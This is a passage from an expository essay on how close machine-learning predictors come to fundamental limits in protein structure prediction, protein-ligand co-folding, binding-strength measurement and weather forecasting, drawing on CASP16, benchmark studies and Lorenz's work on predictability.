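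The number of known structures matters as well as the number of sequences. RNA is also a chain molecule that folds into complicated shapes, but the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. In the 2024 tests, neural networks predicted RNA structures no better than older methods did, and both did badly without a related structure to copy. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) think the shortage of training examples is the most likely reason, although RNA structures may also be inherently harder to predict.

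### The blind test of 2024

The main test of prediction programs is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. Experimenters who are about to publish a protein's structure give the organisers its sequence. Research groups submit predictions before anyone outside the laboratory can see the structure, so nobody can tune a program to the test proteins. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

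In 2020, AlphaFold 2 raised the median GDT_TS of the best predictions above 90. Predictions improved slightly in the 2022 round and hardly at all in the 2024 round, CASP16, even though AlphaFold 3 had just become available. The CASP16 assessors divided larger proteins into domains, which are compact parts that often fold independently, when most groups had failed to predict how the domains were arranged. Yuan and colleagues report that for every resulting unit, at least one group predicted the right fold.

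Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organise CASP, concluded that for most single proteins, predictions probably agree with experiment as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. Their main evidence is that the number of poor predictions continued to fall while the top scores hardly changed. Of 54 units, 33 had a best GDT_TS of at least 90, and nearly all of the other 21 came from proteins with more than 500 residues.

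A plateau is weak evidence of a ceiling when most competitors use the same program. The large majority of groups in CASP16 built on some version of AlphaFold, so they may make the same errors, as related chess engines do. GDT_TS also doesn't change when an error shrinks from 0.9 Å to 0.3 Å. The organisers' conclusion may still be right, but it needs a direct measurement of experimental uncertainty to support it.

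The claim that no fold was missed also depends on choosing the best prediction after seeing the answer, which a biologist with a new protein cannot do. Yuan and colleagues found that any one group came very close to the best available prediction for only about 20% of the units, and that most groups were poor at ranking their own attempts.

One viral protein was difficult to predict because the experimenters had apparently studied a shortened piece of it. The cut end folded back and joined a flat sheet in the rest of the piece. Most predictions showed that end as a long helix sticking out, which is probably how it looks in the complete protein. AlphaFold tends to overlook the effects of cutting or mutating a protein, perhaps because the related sequences in the alignment all come from intact ones. A group that generated many varied predictions submitted the right shape in four of its five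 attempts. Another group later found it among thousands of AlphaFold-based predictions that the organisers had handed out. AlphaFold could therefore produce the correct shape, and the remaining problem was search and selection.

Related sequences can also mislead. Two small domains from a bacterial enzyme contained slightly bent helices, but most groups predicted straight ones. A closely related protein in the same round had no such bends, so the alignment may have favoured the family's usual shape. In another case, AlphaFold tended to predict bends in a long fibre from a virus that infects bacteria. One group knew that fibres of this type are normally straight. It predicted the protein in three overlapping segments, which all came out straight, and joined them.

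### What two crystals of the same protein reveal

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared experiments with each other to gauge how closely a prediction could match an experiment. It used 926 pairs of high-quality crystal structures in which the protein was the same but the molecules had packed together differently. The two structures in a pair never match exactly, because proteins are flexible and neighbouring molecules press on each other in different places in each crystal. Corresponding residues differed by a median of 0.3 Å.

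Terwilliger and colleagues then compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with deposited crystal structures and sorted the residues by the program's own confidence:

| Compared with a deposited crystal structure | Median difference | Residues more than 2 Å away |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, confidence above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| AlphaFold, confidence 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| AlphaFold, confidence 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
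| AlphaFold, confidence below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| A second crystal of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Even the most confident predictions differed from the crystal structure about twice as much as a second crystal structure of the same protein did. The 10% in the first row is a percentage of residues, so a prediction can be accurate for most of a protein's length and badly wrong in one loop.

The last row gives an estimate of the measurement ceiling. Suppose each crystal shifts a residue from its average position by a random amount of typical size s. Two crystals will then differ by about √2 × s, because the squares of independent random shifts add on average. With a difference of 0.3 Å, s is about 0.2 Å. A program that predicted the average position perfectly would still appear wrong by about 0.2 Å when compared with a single crystal. This figure is approximate, because real differences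 include a few very large ones. Part of the apparent error would disappear if the program were given information about how the molecules had packed, which AlphaFold doesn't receive.

In the 102 proteins that Terwilliger and colleagues checked, errors in the deposited crystal structures explain little of the difference between those structures and AlphaFold's predictions. Some researchers had suggested that the predictions might be right and the crystal structures wrong, because experimenters sometimes have to guess where the atoms lie in blurred parts of the electron density map. Terwilliger and colleagues compared both with maps that they had calculated without using the deposited structures. They had used AlphaFold predictions as starting points for the maps, so any remaining bias should have favoured AlphaFold. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the deposited structures averaged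 0.86 and the predictions 0.56. In CASP16, however, predictions did help assessors to suggest possible corrections to three experimental structures.

Much of AlphaFold's excess error consists of gentle bending over long distances, or of domains that are correctly shaped but wrongly positioned relative to each other. Over whole proteins, the typical difference from a crystal structure was 1.0 Å for predictions and 0.6 Å for a second crystal of the same protein. When Terwilliger and colleagues smoothly deformed one structure to remove such long-range differences, both figures fell to 0.4 Å. Locally, then, the predicted backbone was about as close to the crystal structure as another crystal would be.

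AlphaFold clearly had room to improve in placing the side chains, which branch off the backbone and differ between the 20 kinds of amino acid. About 20% of its side chains pointed in a substantially different direction from those in the deposited structure, and at least 7% clearly conflicted with the map. The corresponding figures between two crystals were 6% and 2%. A few misplaced side chains hardly affect a comparison of two proteins' overall shapes, but they can spoil a prediction of how a drug binds.

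### Reconciling the two findings

The CASP organisers found agreement close to the experimental limit, while Terwilliger and colleagues found twice the error of a good experiment. Most of the apparent conflict arises because they measured different things. On GDT_TS, a residue 0.6 Å from its experimental position gets full marks, and side chains don't count. Even experimental structures don't reliably score 100. If 5% of the residues in a second crystal are more than 2 Å from their positions in the first, it loses 5% of the marks at the 2 Å cutoff and at least as many at 1 Å. A median in the low 90s may therefore be close to the highest score that experimental structures would achieve against each other.

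The predictions also differed in how they were chosen. CASP's headline scores use the closest submission for each protein, often after groups had improved the alignment or sampled many shapes. Terwilliger and colleagues took a standard AlphaFold prediction and compared the whole chain, so misplaced domains counted against it. Their proteins had entered the Protein Data Bank between December 2021 and May 2022, and they chose structures that had been relatively difficult to solve. The later date of CASP16 probably explains less, because CASP's top scores had barely risen since 2020.

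For most well-studied single proteins, then, predictions of the backbone's overall path have little room to improve, while predictions of side chains and domain positions have more. Terwilliger and colleagues' sample may overstate AlphaFold's accuracy in one respect, because 86% of the sample's residues had a confidence above 90, compared with only 36% across all human proteins.

### A harder test in 2026

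CASP has responded to the plateau by seeking harder proteins. For the seventeenth round, CASP (2026) asked for proteins that have few known relatives, are embedded in cell membranes or have more than 1,000 residues. It advised experimenters that a protein was probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 could already model it well. Average scores from 2026 will therefore be hard to compare with those from 2024, since a lower average could reflect harder proteins.

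Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first for single proteins in an international structure prediction competition. The team's system gathers additional evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their results. The supercomputer centre itself supplied the news, and the report gives rankings but no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show whether anyone moved closer to the ceiling on difficult proteins.

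### Proteins without a single shape

Some proteins have no single correct structure. At body temperature, molecules constantly jostle one another, and a flexible protein may switch between several shapes. Intrinsically disordered proteins never settle into a stable shape on their own, although some fold when they bind to another molecule. *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (Gopalan and Narayanan, 2025) puts them at 30–40% of human proteins.

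Suppose a loop spends 60% of its time in one position and 40% in another. A program that must name one position will be right at most 60% of the time, however much data and computing power it has. This ceiling comes from asking for a single position when the loop has two. If the task is instead to predict the distribution, a perfect answer is possible, with 60% for the first position and 40% for the second.

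AlphaFold learned mainly from proteins rigid enough for experimenters to determine their structures, and it tends to predict too much order in flexible parts. In CASP16, most groups predicted a helix where a viral protein had a flexible loop. Yuan and colleagues thought the helix might be a real alternative shape, but further experiments would have to test this.

Low confidence can be a useful warning of disorder, but it may also result from AlphaFold having too few related sequences. Gopalan and Narayanan compared AlphaFold 3's confidence with experimental records for 72 largely disordered proteins, counting any residue with a confidence below 70 as disordered. These classifications differed from the records for 32% of residues. This is weak evidence about the error rate, because the sample is small and the cutoff is crude. About a third of the mismatches were in proteins that can fold under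 certain conditions, so AlphaFold may have predicted a shape that the protein takes when a partner is present.

Running AlphaFold repeatedly with different random starting points recovers little of the full range of shapes a protein takes. Zhang and colleagues built a program, FoldScape, that generates shapes at any stage between unfolded and folded. They trained it on about a million shapes from simulations of 10,000 proteins. In their comparison, FoldScape covered 99% of the range of overall sizes a protein passes through, while repeated runs of AlphaFold 3 covered 5%. But AlphaFold was built to predict the folded state, so the comparison mostly confirms that AlphaFold predicts only that state. Covering a wide range also doesn't show that a program gives each shape the right probability.

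FoldScape, like AlphaZero, was trained on data generated from known rules. The rules of chess are exact, but the simulations that produced FoldScape's data were simplified. Many started from a structure predicted by AlphaFold and assumed forces that pull the chain towards it, so an error in that structure would carry over into the training data.

Checking a predicted distribution is also harder than checking a single structure. Many experiments on flexible proteins measure an average over billions of molecules. If the average distance between two ends of a chain is 30 Å, the ends may always be 30 Å apart, or they may be 20 Å apart half the time and 40 Å the other half. CASP plans to score some predictions in 2026 by calculating what such experiments would measure if the predicted distribution were correct. Two different distributions can then earn the same score, and only an experiment that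 distinguishes individual shapes could show which is more accurate.

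## Protein complexes and bound drug molecules

Many drugs are small molecules that work by fitting into a pocket, a hollow on the surface of a protein. If chemists know how a molecule sits there, they can work out which parts of it to change. Programs are much less reliable at predicting how the molecule sits in the pocket than at predicting the shape of the protein alone.

AlphaFold 3 is a co-folding model, which predicts the joint structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it. The user supplies the protein's sequence and the chemical structure of the bound molecule, or ligand. A large network turns these into a table of how each pair of parts relates, much as AlphaFold 2 does. A second network then starts from random atom positions and moves them step by step into a structure. Different random numbers lead to different structures, so AlphaFold 3 generates five structures for each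 seed (the number that fixes the random choices) and returns the one with the highest confidence score.

### Familiar and unfamiliar complexes

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested how much cofolding models depend on having seen something similar in training. Their test, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 high-resolution structures of proteins with ligands, all released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of the four models tested. These were AlphaFold 3 and three models of very similar design, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1.

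Laboratories often publish many structures of one protein with similar molecules, so a complex released after the training data may still closely resemble it. Škrinjar and colleagues therefore compared each complex with its closest match in the training data. They multiplied the share of the pocket that the two complexes had in common by how much their ligands overlapped in shape and chemical features. If 80% of the pocket matches and the ligands overlap by 50%, the similarity is 40 out of 100. They counted a prediction as a success if the ligand's atoms were typically within 2 Å of their experimental positions and the ligand's distances from the surrounding protein were also accurate.

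All four models did worse on less familiar complexes. IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models* puts the success rate at about 20% for the most novel ligand positions. *The LiPP Benchmark Set for Modeling Lipid–Protein Complexes* reports that AlphaFold 3 succeeded on up to 80.5% of PoseBusters, a widely used older test made up mostly of familiar complexes (87% have a similarity above 50). On 36 complexes of proteins with fatty molecules that no model had seen in training, AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 47.2%. The tests differ in their scoring and their molecules, so they show only roughly how large the drop is.

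The unfamiliar complexes mostly involved familiar proteins. Even at a similarity of 30 to 40, the protein shared on average more than 60% of its sequence and over 80% of its pocket with its closest match. The models usually found the pocket but often placed the ligand in it the wrong way.

Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar complexes are simply harder by using docking, an older method in which a program tries many positions for the ligand in a fixed protein structure and scores each with approximate physics. They gave the program the protein's exact experimental shape and the location of the pocket, and counted the best of 25 attempts. Its success hardly depended on how similar a complex was to the co-folding models' training data. The co-folding models' low scores on unfamiliar complexes are therefore not evidence that higher accuracy is impossible. Docking can't be used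 this way in practice, because the exact shape comes from the structure the program is supposed to predict. When the shape was predicted by AlphaFold 3 instead, docking also did worse on unfamiliar complexes.

For complexes similar to those in the training data, a very simple method came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy. It copied the ligand's position from the most similar training structure and adjusted it slightly to avoid collisions. The comparison overstates how well copying works, because Škrinjar and colleagues used the correct answer to choose which structure to copy, but it shows how accurate a model could be without capturing why a molecule binds.

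*Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, by couteiral, describes an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Researchers took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy, and replaced every residue in the binding pocket with glycine, which removed the side chains that hold the ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three other models still put the ATP in its original position. They did so again when the researchers replaced the same residues with phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket.

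Models can also place a drug in the wrong pocket. Some drugs bind at an allosteric site, away from the main site, where the protein performs its primary function. In *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, Walters repeated an AstraZeneca test of such drugs with the newer model Boltz-2, which put most of them in the main site, typically 10 to 20 Å from their actual positions. This may be because the Protein Data Bank has hundreds of structures with ligands in main sites and only a few with ligands in allosteric sites.

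### One viral protein, 489 molecules

Chemists on a drug project usually study one protein for years, so they need accurate predictions for many new molecules in the same pocket. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tested such predictions on Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. They had unpublished crystal structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, and 489 of these were clear enough to check predictions against.

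AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and a docking program placed 40%. Kim and colleagues compared each ligand with the most similar one in the training data and found no meaningful relation between chemical similarity and accuracy. AlphaFold 3 placed some molecules that were quite unlike any in the training data to within 1 Å.

The two studies measured similarity differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Runs N' Poses. Kim and colleagues compared the chemical structures of the ligands, while Škrinjar and colleagues compared their positions in the pocket. Two molecules with different chemical structures can still fill the same space and touch the same residues. The Mac1 ligands all bind in one site and make several of the same contacts, and up to 326 structures from the group's earlier work were public before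 the models' training cutoffs. A model could therefore have learned the usual way of binding to Mac1 and applied it to new molecules. That would be useful to a drug project, but it would not help much with a protein whose ligands bind in an unfamiliar way.

AlphaFold 3's predictions of protein movement support this reading. In 19 of the Mac1 structures, a piece of the protein's backbone had twisted, and in 20 others a loop had swung open by about 8 Å. AlphaFold 3 predicted four of the twists, none of the openings, and eight twists that had not happened. It often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong, which would be surprising if it were calculating the forces between the two. Neighbouring molecules in the crystal, which AlphaFold 3 had no information about, may have caused some of these movements. But *Assessing State-Specific Accuracy of Cofolding Models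 for Kinases and GPCRs* also found correctly placed ligands in wrongly shaped proteins, in two large families of drug targets.

### Finding a good structure and recognising it

Generating more structures with a model is a form of search. It helps only if the model sometimes produces the right structure and its confidence score can be used to identify that structure.

Suppose each structure has a 5% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 25 is right is

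1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%.

A score that always picked out a correct structure would raise the success rate from 5% to 72%, where 5% is the rate from choosing at random. A wrong protein complex can be harder to recognise than a wrong key to a cipher, because it can look plausible.

Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Co-Folding with a Soup of Representations*, give figures that separate the two steps. They drew 25 structures of each complex from AlphaFold 3, five from each of five seeds:

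| Type of complex | Average success of the 25 | Success of the most confident one |
|---|---|---|
| Antibody and its target | 43.3% | 52.4% |
| Protein and ligand | 62.2% | 61.2% |
| Two proteins | 74.1% | 74.1% |

The middle column shows the average result of choosing at random. For antibodies, the immune proteins that bind to invaders, extra structures help because choosing by confidence score picks out some of the better ones. For ligands, choosing by the score was no better than chance.

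Škrinjar and colleagues also found that the ligand position that AlphaFold 3 ranked first was usually not much better than a random one. Using five seeds instead of one produced better positions, but the ranking did not select them. Even choosing the best of the 25 positions by comparing them with the known structure did not remove the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar complexes. For many of those complexes, the model never produced a correct position, so no ranking method could have helped.

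The candidates' scores can be so close that rounding errors determine which one ranks first. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, ran AlphaFold 3 on two generations of Google's AI chips with the same inputs and seeds. Changing the chip changed the top-ranked candidate in 18% of 300 predictions, though the structures barely changed. Changing the seed had a larger effect, switching the top choice between correct and incorrect in about 10% of cases.

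The strongest evidence that search helps comes from CASP16, the 2024 round of the blind prediction test. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, the best groups that built on AlphaFold clearly beat its default predictions for complexes. They improved the alignments of related sequences, modelled parts of proteins instead of whole ones and generated very large numbers of structures. Since they used much the same networks as everyone else, the default settings must have left some of the networks' ability unused. The result doesn't isolate the effect of search, because better alignments also give the networks more information.

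Recognizing the best structure was a bottleneck here too. The two leading approaches, MULTICOM and Kiharalab, did best when the assessors counted the best of each group's several submissions, but their lead shrank when only each group's first choice counted. Another group, PEZYFoldings, was notably better at putting its best structure first. Single proteins have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* reports that MULTICOM's first choice had the right fold for 97.6% of the domains in CASP16, while the best of its five choices did for all of them.

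More than 30% of the complexes in CASP16 were very difficult to predict, especially those with antibodies, and each group got only about a quarter of the difficult ones right. One group, kozakovvajda, succeeded on over 60% of the antibody complexes without relying mainly on AlphaFold. Antibody complexes can therefore be predicted correctly much more often than most AlphaFold-based methods managed that year.

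Combining existing networks can also improve their predictions. Jang and colleagues built SoupFold, which translates the internal tables of several co-folding models into the format of one of them and averages the results. With OpenDDE, this raised success on antibodies from 59% to 68%. It also solved some three-part complexes for which none of a hundred structures from the separate models had been right. Evidently the models had learned different things about these complexes, and none had used all the available information.

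SoupFold helped much less with unfamiliar ligands. On a low-similarity subset of Runs N' Poses, its best success rate was 28.9%, the same as AlphaFold 3 alone. Averaging several models cannot supply information that all of them lack.

### What newer and larger models have achieved

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced its IsoDDE system in a report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*. The company claims that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses. Dubach, in *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, gives the figures as 50% for IsoDDE and roughly 23% for AlphaFold 3, and adds that IsoDDE did 2.3 times as well as AlphaFold 3 on antibodies.

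If the 50% is right, AlphaFold 3's performance on unfamiliar ligands was less than half of what was possible. But these are the developer's own results, and outsiders cannot repeat the test. Scientific American reports that the company is keeping the model private and that scientists building open tools can only guess how it works. The structures in Runs N' Poses are public, unlike those in CASP, so outsiders also have to trust that the company kept them out of training. They cannot tell whether the gain comes from a better design or from private data. couteiral suspects some of both and regards IsoDDE as an incremental improvement.

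In 2026 the OpenBind consortium tested six co-folding models, not including IsoDDE, on 802 complexes of a single viral enzyme. Genesis Molecular AI reports in *Zero-shot Pearl System Surpasses All Cofolding Models on OpenBind* (2026) that its system, built on another private model, Pearl, beat all six, but this too is a developer's claim. Pearl's training data include artificial examples generated from physics. Walters notes that an earlier version of Pearl improved on other models in Runs N' Poses but still did much worse on unfamiliar complexes.

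Researchers at ByteDance enlarged the network in a model described in *SeedFold* (2025), which stores up to 512 numbers for each pair of parts, while earlier models store 128. Increasing this from 128 to 256 produced the biggest improvement. A further increase to 512 helped less and brought the model to 923 million parameters, up from the original 432 million. Doubling the number of layers helped less than widening them.

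SeedFold beat AlphaFold 3 on most protein tasks, so network size had limited earlier models to some extent. SeedFold was also trained on 26.5 million structures, but only about 180,000 of these came from experiments. The rest were protein structures predicted with AlphaFold 2. These predictions contain no drug molecules, so a larger network can learn a lot about proteins from them but nothing directly about how drugs bind.

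### Is the evolutionary record running out?

couteiral argues that progress has slowed because the field depends on co-evolution, the tendency of touching residues to change together over millions of years. AlphaFold 2 was extremely good at reading this record in single proteins. The record is weaker for pairs of proteins and weaker still for proteins bound to DNA. For drugs it doesn't exist, because a molecule made in a laboratory has no ancestors. Related molecules are also a poor substitute for related sequences. In one series of drug candidates, adding a single methyl group, a carbon atom with its hydrogens, changed the strength of binding 250-fold.

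He considers two other explanations, a shortage of data and a shortage of computing power, and finds both too weak. The Protein Data Bank grew only from about 140,000 structures in 2018 to about 240,000, but companies with billions of dollars could have paid for more. He estimates that training AlphaFold 2 would cost only about $80,000 at 2026 prices.

Antibodies complicate this argument. The immune system creates them by shuffling and rapidly mutating genes, so they too lack a useful evolutionary record, yet models have become fairly good at predicting and even designing them. couteiral argues that antibodies differ mainly in a few loops, which limits the possibilities, and that the network has learned enough about which shapes are stable to choose well among them. This fits the finding that sampling more structures helps with antibodies.

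Alignments may also matter less than AlphaFold's design suggests. According to *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking*, AlphaFold 3 became substantially worse at placing ligands when it had no alignments, but Chai-1 without alignments did about as well as AlphaFold 3 with them. Chai-1 may have learned some evolutionary patterns during training, so this result doesn't show that it needs no evolutionary information.

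The main reply to couteiral, which he partly shares, is that new experiments can supply data missing from the evolutionary record. OpenBind plans to produce 500,000 structures of proteins with ligands in five years, about twice as many as the Protein Data Bank now holds. Drug companies also have thousands of unpublished structures, and Walters describes a project that lets models learn from these without requiring the companies to reveal them.

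Whether more training data improves predictions of how drug molecules bind to proteins will depend on which structures it includes. Škrinjar and colleagues found that models did better on unfamiliar complexes when the ligand had more than 100 close relatives in the training data. Most of these ligands were natural molecules that bind in many different pockets. Boltz-2 had almost two more years of data than Boltz-1, with over 25,000 extra entries, but was no better at unfamiliar complexes. Most new entries resemble old ones because laboratories keep studying the same proteins. Company data may have this problem too, because a drug project can produce hundreds of structures of one protein bound to closely related molecules.

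Evolutionary data may well have little left to add to ligand prediction, but that limits only one method. The docking experiment showed that approximate physics can place unfamiliar ligands about as well as familiar ones when given the protein's correct shape. As with single proteins that have few known relatives, the shortfall would be a search limit for a computer with unlimited power. For models that learn from examples, it behaves like an information limit, because generating more candidate structures helps little and only the right kind of new data seems likely to help a lot.

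### The noise in measurements of binding strength

Chemists also want to know how tightly a molecule binds. Laboratories measure this as the concentration needed to produce a given effect, such as blocking half of a protein's activity. They usually compare strengths on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a tenfold difference in concentration.

Repeated measurements of the same molecule differ, which limits how accurate any predictor can appear to be, as Ross and colleagues pointed out in 2023. Suppose each measurement has a random error of typically 0.4 units, or a factor of 2.5. Measurements from two laboratories will then typically differ by about 0.57 units. As with two crystals of the same protein, even a perfect program would appear to be wrong by 0.4 units when compared with one of these measurements.

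The same errors limit the correlation between predictions and measurements. If the random errors have typical size s and the measured strengths have a spread of S, the highest correlation a perfect predictor can expect is

r = √(1 − s²/S²).

With s = 0.4 and S = 1, the maximum correlation is 0.92. If the molecules are more alike and S is only 0.6, the maximum falls to 0.75, even though the predictor and the laboratory are no worse. A correlation of 0.7 could therefore be close to the maximum for one set of molecules and far below it for another.

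Measurement error sets this ceiling, so better experiments can raise it. Averaging four independent measurements of each molecule would halve the random error to 0.2 units. Errors that a laboratory makes consistently don't average out, and a program trained on that laboratory's results could learn to reproduce them and so seem more accurate than it is.

Present models seem to have room to improve as well. For 202 of the Mac1 ligands, Boltz-2's predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the measured strengths, but they were wrong by an average of 1.19 units, a factor of about 15, mostly because they overestimated the strengths. After Kim and colleagues fitted a straight line to correct this, the average error fell to 0.54 units, only slightly better than the 0.68 they would have got by predicting the average strength for every molecule.

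Kim and colleagues also tried the harder problem of picking out which molecules bind at all. They used hundreds of molecules that docking programs had proposed for three other proteins and laboratories had then tested. AlphaFold 3's confidence score was worse at this than either the docking score or Boltz-2's predicted binding strength, and for one of the proteins, a dopamine receptor, it was slightly worse than chance. Docking had an advantage because it had chosen most of the candidates. Noise in the measurements can't explain much of AlphaFold 3's failure, because the docking scores and Boltz-2 did better against the same laboratory results.

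## Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have decades of records and know the equations that govern moving air, but they don't know exactly what the atmosphere is doing now. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites leave much of the air unmeasured. Forecasting centres therefore combine the latest measurements with a recent short forecast to estimate the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity everywhere. Every forecast starts from such an estimate, which meteorologists call the initial conditions.

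A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations of motion for each box in time steps of a few minutes. An AI weather model replaces the equations with a neural network, usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The network predicts the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, then uses that prediction as its next input. Once trained, such models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026).

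### How far ahead forecasts reach

Meteorologists usually score a global forecast on how well it predicts the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly half its value at sea level. They subtract the normal height for the date from both the forecast and observed heights, then correlate the two maps of departures. A correlation of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. A score of 0.6 is commonly treated as the threshold for a useful forecast.

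*What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that, by this measure, the best physics-based forecasts were useful for about ten days, up from seven days three decades earlier. Forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks improved even faster. The average error of five-day forecasts in 2016 was smaller than that of two-day forecasts in 1990.

AI models have since matched or beaten the best physics-based models on common measures for up to ten days. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, add that AI models now rival physics-based ones in probabilistic forecasts about a month ahead. But the leading AI models still depend on physics-based ones for their training data and usually their initial conditions. They can also do worse on record-breaking extremes, which their training data don't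 contain. For Typhoon Saola in 2023, two AI models forecast broadly realistic tracks for the first few days but predicted the storm's intensity poorly. A small additional model, trained to correct the intensity, recovered much of the missing skill.

Some of the AI models' good scores come from hedging. Suppose a town will be at either 10 °C or 20 °C, with equal probability, depending on when a front arrives. A forecast of 15 °C is always wrong by 5 degrees, which gives a squared error of 25. A forecast of 10 °C has a squared error of 0 half the time and 100 the other half, so it averages 50. A network that learns by reducing squared error will therefore predict 15 °C, a temperature that won't occur. Over a whole map, this kind of averaging blurs storms and fronts.

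AI weather forecasts have improved more than some experts thought possible. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that forecasting from past data would need about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and predict that the same weather would follow. Neural networks instead interpolate between past days, and can apply what they learn from one region to another. About 40 years of records have been enough for them to compete with physics-based forecasts.

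### Two ways for an error to grow

Suppose that an error in the initial conditions doubles every T days. If it starts at size e₀, it reaches an unacceptable size E after

t = T × log₂(E / e₀) days.

Each halving of the initial error e₀ raises the logarithm by one, which extends the forecast by T days. Heninger and Johnson's logarithmic return works the same way. Each extra day requires a more precise measurement than the last, but a precise enough measurement could extend the forecast to any range.

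The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described chaos in a very simple model in 1963. In 1969 he proposed that the atmosphere might be even harder to predict than that model. Air moves in eddies of many sizes, from gusts to depressions thousands of kilometres across. Small eddies turn over faster than large ones, so errors in them double faster and then spread to the larger eddies around them. Measuring eddies half as wide therefore extends the forecast by less than the previous halving did.

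How much less depends on how the energy of the wind is divided among eddies of different sizes. In turbulence theory, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to

(k³ E(k))^(−1/2),

where k is the number of eddies that fit into a given distance and E(k) is the energy at that size. If E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3), a common pattern in turbulence, the turnover time is proportional to k^(−2/3). Eddies half as wide then turn over in 63% of the time.

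Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes five days to spread from eddies 2,000 km wide to eddies 4,000 km wide. It would take 63% of that time to spread from 1,000 km to 2,000 km, and so on down. The total for an error that starts in infinitely small eddies is

5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.3 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

The first three terms alone add up to about ten days. If instruments could record every eddy down to a millimetre, the remaining terms would add less than half a second.

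The sum has no limit if the energy falls as k⁻³ or faster, because each turnover time is then at least as long as the one before. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) traces the use of turnover times in this series to Lilly. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's own model is that he used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for the k^(−5/3) pattern.

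A finite limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast doesn't depend specifically on eddies. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) derives such a limit by assuming that the relative growth rate of an error rises as the error shrinks, following a power law. If de/dt = a e^(1−s), with s above zero, an error that starts arbitrarily close to zero reaches size E within E^s / (a s) days. The paper lists estimates of this limit for the atmosphere ranging from 7 to 15 days.

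When Lorenz talked about the butterfly in 1972, he was discussing his 1969 paper, as Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains, but people usually use "the butterfly effect" for any system in which small causes have large effects. To avoid confusion, *The real butterfly effect*, a 2014 paper, reserves the name in its title for an absolute limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach. This limit would make forecasts beyond a certain date impossible no matter how much data and computing were available, whereas ordinary chaos only makes long forecasts harder.

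### Where the two weeks came from

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument for an absolute limit. In 1966 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney reported on experiments with early computer models of the global atmosphere. Researchers ran a model twice from slightly different starting states and measured how quickly the two runs diverged. According to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, the panel relied particularly on a model that Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa had developed at UCLA, in which small errors doubled in about five days. At that rate an error grows sevenfold in two weeks, which is consistent with a two-week limit if the starting error is about a seventh of the largest possible one.

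The panel put the limit at about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer, an estimate that later became controversial. According to one account quoted in the same history, there is no reason for a fixed limit, since it should vary with the season, region, height above the ground and size of the weather system. In UCAR's *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, a modeller who showed Charney a similar experiment recalls that the error levelled off only after three to four weeks.

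Errors grew faster in later models. Lorenz (1975) gave a doubling time of four days for the simplest models and two to four days for larger ones. *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (Lorenz, 1982) showed how to use ordinary forecasts to estimate how much forecasting could improve. If ECMWF forecasts Saturday's weather on Monday and again on Tuesday, the difference between the two forecasts behaves like a small error inside the model, and comparing pairs made further ahead shows how it grows. The model's real errors grow faster because the model is also imperfect. Lorenz compared both kinds of growth over 100 days of forecasts and concluded that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as seven-day forecasts were then. The useful range later grew from about seven days to ten, so his estimate held up well.

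### What better initial conditions would buy

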